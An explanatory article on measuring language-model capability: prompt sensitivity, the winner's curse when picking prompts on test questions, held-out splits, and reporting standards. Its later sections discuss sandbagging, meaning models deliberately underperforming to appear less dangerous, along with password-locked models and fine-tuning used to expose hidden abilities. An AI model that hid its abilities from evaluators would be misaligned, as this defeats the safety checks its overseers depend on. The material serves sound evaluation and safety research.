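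A model can also answer different questions correctly under different prompts. In Cheng and colleagues' test, Llama 3.1 8B solved about 86% of the GSM8K problems whether or not the prompt included examples, but it solved about 93% under at least one of the two prompts. Some of the extra seven points may be luck, but the rest is evidence of ability that neither score shows. A user without the answer key couldn't simply run both prompts to reach 93%, because they wouldn't know which answer to trust when the two conflicted.

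### Choosing the best prompt on the test questions

Trying more prompts helps an evaluator avoid underestimating a model, but reporting the highest score overestimates it. Suppose that 20 prompts all have a true accuracy of 60%, and that the evaluator scores each on 100 questions. Chance alone gives each score a standard deviation of

√(0.6 × 0.4 / 100) = 0.049

or 4.9 points. If the prompts' errors are independent, the best of N scores on n questions is on average about

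p + κ × √(p(1 − p) / n)

where p is the true accuracy and κ is the average value of the largest of N random draws from a standard normal distribution. For 20 draws, κ is 1.87. The best prompt therefore scores about 60 + 1.87 × 4.9, or 69%, although it is no better than the other 19. The expected best score depends on how many prompts and questions the evaluator uses:

| Equally good prompts tried | 100 questions | 400 questions | 1,600 questions |
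|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| 5 | 66% | 63% | 61% |
| 20 | 69% | 65% | 62% |
| 100 | 72% | 66% | 63% |

Statisticians call this the winner's curse. The same effect lowers the worst score, so the worst of the 20 prompts would score about 51% on 100 questions. A report that a prompt lowered accuracy by nine points is therefore weak evidence of harm if the researchers picked that prompt from 20 after seeing the results.

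Evaluators usually give every prompt the same questions, which reduces the inflation. If the 100 questions happen to be easy, all 20 scores rise together, so this shared error doesn't affect which prompt scores highest. If shared error makes up a fraction ρ of the error variance, the inflation is multiplied by √(1 − ρ). With ρ at one half, the inflation falls from 9.2 points to 6.5, and the best prompt scores about 66%.

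Scoring the chosen prompt on new questions removes the inflation. Its expected score there is 60%, because luck on the first set doesn't affect the second. New questions are needed even though prompting leaves the model's parameters unchanged. *A Methodological Guide on Using Large Language Models for Reproducible Text Annotation* (2026) explains that their purpose is to keep the researcher's choice of prompt from biasing the final estimate, not to stop the model from memorising the data.

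Real prompts differ in quality, so part of the winner's lead is usually genuine. If the true accuracies have a variance of s² and the separate errors a variance of e², the genuine share of the winner's lead over the average prompt is about

s² / (s² + e²)

In the example, e² is 24 if the errors are independent. If the prompts' true accuracies have a standard deviation of 2 points, s² is 4 and the genuine share is 4/28, or 14%. The highest-scoring of 20 prompts then scores about 10 points above the average one, but its true accuracy is only about 1.4 points higher.

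### Measured inflation

In *The Winner's Curse in LLM Self-Improvement Loops*, Hu and Tang (2026) measured the effect in systems that improve their own prompts. In each round, a small Qwen model wrote four new versions of its instructions, and the system adopted the best one if it scored higher than the current version. The system used the same questions to compare versions in every round. Hu and Tang then scored the final instructions on 600 questions that the system had never used.

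The final selection score was 13 to 20 points higher than accuracy on new questions with 16 selection questions, and 1 to 5 points higher with 256. In runs where the researchers also scored every candidate on the held-out questions, only 4% to 39% of rewrites after the first round were real improvements. When they simulated selection with 16 questions, the winner's lead over the other candidates on new questions was 1% to 51% of its measured lead.

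Established prompt optimizers had the same problem. With 16 selection questions, validation scores overstated the gain from GEPA by 26 points and the gain from MIPROv2 by 7. *Towards Reliable LLM Evaluation* (2026) likewise found that the overstatement grew with the number of candidates searched.

A prompt with an inflated score may still be an improvement. In Hu and Tang's experiments, a larger selection set also led to better final prompts for sorting questions by type, but not for GSM8K. Scoring the first and last instructions on 64 unused questions removed the average bias, but with so few questions, individual estimates of the gain were still off by about 6 points.

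Choosing prompts by their test scores probably inflated the gain in Aali and colleagues' study only slightly, because they compared just five methods on more than 5,000 questions. Their headline gain of 6% uses each model's best prompt. Zero-shot chain-of-thought alone raised the six models' average from 60.5% to 66.2%, or 5.7 points, so choosing the best method for each model added at most about half a point. The reversals between Claude and o3-mini on MMLU-Pro don't depend on choosing a prompt for each model, since Claude led when both received the same chain-of-thought prompt.

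### Testing whether a gain is real

An evaluator with no new questions left can at least compare the best gain with the gain expected by chance. Marchenko and Somov (2026) did this in *Inflated, Deflated, Model-Specific* for prompts meant to help a model with its worst group. In one test, Gemma 3 12B judged whether online comments were toxic. The comments mentioned eight different identities, such as religions and races, and the usual measure of success is the rise in the lowest of the eight accuracies.

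To estimate how much the best prompt would gain by chance, the researchers drew 4,000 new samples from the test questions and rescored every prompt on each. They subtracted each prompt's measured gain from its rescored gains, leaving only the random variation, and recorded the largest result in each sample. All prompts were rescored on the same questions, so the method accounts for errors they have in common. The best of the 36 prompts had gained 1.9 points, less than the 2.7 points that the best of 36 equally good prompts would have gained on average by chance.

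Using the lowest group's score as the result can also hide a real gain. In a test with six languages, one prompt raised accuracy on Amharic, the weakest language, by 6.1 points. German then slipped slightly and became the weakest, so the official gain was only 2.4 points and not statistically significant.

Four prompts did produce significant gains for the group that had been weakest at the start. Marchenko and Somov ran them unchanged on GPT-4o-mini and Qwen3-235B. None of the gains reappeared on either model, and three of the eight results were significant losses. Luck in the first test could explain why a gain disappeared on another model, but it can't easily explain a significant loss, so the prompts had probably become specific to Gemma.

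If an evaluator tunes a prompt on one model and uses it to compare several, the comparison favours that model. Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen found it important to tune for each model separately, because some responded especially well to examples and others were sensitive to the temperature setting.

### Abilities that prompts don't reach

A model may score low because it responds poorly to a particular prompt, but it might also underperform on purpose, for instance to appear less dangerous. Researchers call this sandbagging. Better prompts may then fail to reveal the model's ability, however many the evaluator tries. *What Lies Beyond Perception* (2026) argues that tests of behaviour alone can't establish an upper limit on a model's capability unless the model cooperates, because a model that has an ability can behave exactly like one that lacks it.

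*Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models* (2024) describes models deliberately trained to show certain abilities only when the prompt contains a password. Without the password, the models act like weaker ones, and finding another prompt that unlocks the abilities is very hard. An evaluator who relied on prompting alone would badly underestimate such a model.

Further training worked much better. Fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations was often enough to recover the hidden ability, even when the demonstrations came from only one part of the subject. When the researchers had no demonstrations but could judge answers, they used reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers. This often worked too, though less reliably.

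These results are a reason to include fine-tuning when an evaluator has to show that a model lacks an ability, but they don't show that fine-tuning always reveals hidden abilities. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025), which also reports success with training-based elicitation, warns that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that underperform because of their own goals or reasoning. Its sandbagging models all came from one base model, Llama 3.3 70B.

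Fine-tuning can also make it unclear whether a model already had an ability or learned it from the training. A few demonstrations can hardly teach a model a whole subject, so a large improvement after training on a few is good evidence that the ability was already there. After thousands of demonstrations, the model may have learned something new. This difference matters less if the evaluator wants to know what a determined user could obtain, because a user with access to the model's parameters could do the same training.

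### When elicitation puts a bound on risk

*When does capability elicitation bound risk?*, from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, sets out what an evaluator has to show before a low score can support a claim of safety. It defines a capability evaluation as one that produces an upper bound on how much harm of a given kind a model could do in a particular setting. The evaluator chooses a measure of risk, builds a safer task that resembles the dangerous one, elicits the model's best performance on that task, and extrapolates to the real danger. In the elicitation step, the evaluator has to rule out both that someone else will get more out of the model and that the model will do more in real use than it did in the test.

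The first argument depends on the testers having at least as much skill and putting in at least as much effort as the people who might misuse the model. Redwood's example is a team of 100 full-time contractors standing in for lone terrorists. The argument applies only to a fixed setting, because elicitation methods improve. A company that keeps a model on its own servers can repeat the test as new methods appear and respond to the results. It can't do that once it has released the model's parameters, and no team can match all the researchers who might then work on the model.

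A skilled team that tries only elaborate prompts may still fail this comparison, because the misuser might type a plain question, which works better for some models. The team has to test simple prompts as well as elaborate ones.

The second possibility is harder to rule out, since something in real use might trigger an ability that the test did not. Redwood considers two methods. One is to prompt a version of the model that its developer has trained to follow all requests, including harmful ones. For this to give a bound, three claims must hold:

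1. The evaluator has listed the ways in which the model might underperform.
2. Training the model to be helpful has removed most of them.
3. The rest are unlikely.

Ordinary refusals probably meet the second condition, because a model that avoids harmful tasks will also avoid them in training, where the developer can correct it. Sandbagging might not, because a model could sandbag on only a few important tests. Redwood's list also includes imitating how a person would do the task. Worked examples can cause a similar problem, because the human method they demonstrate can be worse than the one the model would have used.

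The other method is to fine-tune the model on the dangerous skill. This works only if the model would also underperform on the training tasks and training removes the underperformance, and either condition can fail. Suppose an evaluator splits ten dangerous tasks evenly between a training set and a test set. If the model underperforms only on collusion with other models, and that task is in the test set, training won't correct the underperformance. Training also requires demonstrators or graders who can recognise the model's best work. Humans may not know what that looks like, since models sometimes succeed with unusual strategies. On one set of research tasks, for example, AI agents checked their score about eight times as often as human experts did.

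Redwood judged that models at the time of writing were not capable of such targeted sandbagging, so prompting would be enough to evaluate them. It offered three kinds of supporting evidence: the model can't work out how to sandbag, its scores follow the trend of earlier models, and it doesn't fail easy problems while solving hard ones. Evaluators have to repeat this judgement for each new model, because it depends on the model's limits. The third kind of evidence is also ambiguous if the prompt is poor, because a bad format instruction can make a model fail easy problems without any intent to hide an ability.

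### How evaluators search for a model's best performance

In its protocol, the AI Security Institute asks its researchers to establish a baseline, run a pilot study and keep test material out of the tuning process. They report negative results as well as positive ones, so that colleagues don't repeat failed experiments. The institute also tells them to fix severe failures and try every prompting technique that could help, including chain-of-thought.

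For question-and-answer tests, Grosse-Holz and Jorgensen describe three separate sets of questions, one for worked examples, one for comparing techniques, and one for the final score. The institute usually samples five answers per question and averages their grades. Ideally, it would repeat the elicitation for each type of user, with only the tools that user would have. In practice, it runs the elicitation once, with the widest range of techniques, to estimate what a highly skilled user could achieve. They call this a compromise because it does not measure typical performance.

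The elicitation guidelines in the *autonomy evals guide* from METR, a non-profit that tests AI agents, sort failures by how easily someone could fix them. Some failures are spurious, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, a refusal or a simple formatting mistake. The evaluator fixes these even during the final test, or counts the attempt as a success. Others are real, such as a mistake about a difficult technical concept. The evaluator tries to reduce these on practice tasks but leaves them in the final score. Trade-offs fall in between, because a fix for one task may cause trouble on another. For example, an agent may check every step so carefully that it runs out of tokens, much as a request for long reasoning can lower a score under a token limit.

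This approach makes underestimation less likely, but the evaluator has to decide which failures are spurious, and a lenient evaluator could inflate the score. METR's guidelines therefore call for a written explanation of every failed attempt so that an outsider can check these decisions. METR described the guidelines as informed guesses that it had not yet confirmed by experiment.

Evaluators may not have enough time to find the limits of a model's capability. METR, for example, couldn't confidently set an upper bound on the abilities of OpenAI's o1 models in the time it had to test them. Small changes to the agent's software had raised performance substantially, and many of the remaining failures still looked fixable.

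### What evaluators disclose

Official guidance became more specific in 2026. In January, the US standards agency NIST published a draft on automated benchmark tests and asked for comments in *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*. NAAIMES, an international network of government bodies from nine countries and the European Union, then built on that draft in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026). The network warns that without effective elicitation, evaluators can badly misjudge a model, either by missing abilities it doesn't show under the default settings or by overfitting the elicitation.

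NAAIMES recommends looking closely at two to five questions first, tuning on 70% to 80% of the questions and keeping 20% to 30% for the final score. On a 100-question benchmark, that would leave 20 to 30 questions for the final score. With 25 questions and a true accuracy of 60%, the standard error is almost 10 percentage points, so the score would be unbiased but nearly useless. NAAIMES notes that the number of questions matters more than the percentage. On a small benchmark, an evaluator should probably try fewer prompts and keep more questions for the final score.

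The guidance also lists what evaluators should record about the prompts and settings:

- every change to the prompt or settings, the reason for it and its effect
- the temperature, the reasoning effort and the company that served the model
- how many times the model answered each question, and whether the score is an average, a majority vote or the best of several attempts
- whether the model's safeguards were on

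Even the provider can affect the score, because two companies may run the same model with different context limits or compressed parameters. NAAIMES largely leaves agents to other documents, so it contains less about tools.

Published results often omit such details. *PREP-Eval*, by Carro, Burnell and colleagues, examined recent system cards, the reports that developers publish alongside their models. The cards contained very little information about why the developer had chosen the reported benchmarks or whether it had run others. Leaving out unflattering benchmarks creates the same bias as leaving out unsuccessful prompts. If a developer ran 20 tests and reported the five best, setting aside separate questions for tuning within each test would not remove this bias.

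PREP-Eval is a reporting protocol with six phases: goals, design, project plan, data collection, analysis, and conclusions. After the third phase, the evaluators register their plan in a repository that records the date. They can still change the plan, but the final report has to list and explain the changes. Readers can then tell whether the evaluators had planned a prompt or adopted it after seeing a disappointing score. Registration doesn't show whether the planned prompt was good, so it complements elicitation rather than replacing it.

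### A procedure for testing one model

These practices combine into a procedure that allows for prompts that hurt as well as prompts that help:

1. **Write down the claim first.** Decide whether the result should describe typical performance, the best performance found or a limit on what a user could obtain.
2. **Divide the questions before writing any prompts.** Keep enough for the final test to detect the difference that matters, and use none of them for examples or tuning.
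3. **Start with a plain prompt.** State the task and the answer format, leave ample room for the reply and read some of the replies. Check whether the model reasons in writing when the prompt asks only for an answer, since that changes the baseline.
4. **Change one element at a time on the tuning questions.** Keep the plain prompt as a candidate throughout, because later additions may lower the score.
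5. **Give each model its own tuning.** In a comparison, allow every model the same number of trials and score them all in the same way.
6. **Fix the prompts and settings, then run the final test.** Include the plain prompt and sample several answers per question.
7. **Report every condition.** Give the full prompts, the number of prompts tried, the settings, the tools and the results that got worse.

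The final report should also separate wrong answers from missing ones. Suppose a model answers 500 final questions under two prompts:

| Result | Plain prompt | Examples and written reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 310 | 300 |
| Wrong | 120 | 90 |
| Declined to answer | 40 | 30 |
| Unreadable reply | 30 | 80 |
| Score on all questions | 62% | 60% |
| Score on readable answers | 72% | 77% |

The elaborate prompt seems to lower accuracy by 2 points, but it also produced 50 more unreadable replies. With this prompt, the model may be better at the task but worse at following the format. The 77% doesn't establish this, because the unreadable replies may have come from the hardest questions. The next step would be to fix the format using the tuning questions and test again. If the evaluator used these replies to decide on the fix, the second test needs new final questions.

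A company that plans to use the elaborate prompt unchanged should expect about 60%, since its program won't be able to parse those 80 replies either. A researcher who wants to show that the model has the ability can use the 62% as a lower bound, after allowing for guessing and a margin of about 4 points for chance. A safety evaluator couldn't conclude from either figure that the model can't do better. To support that conclusion, the evaluator would also have to try other prompts, tools, repeated attempts and probably fine-tuning, and then argue that people who might misuse the model couldn't get better results.
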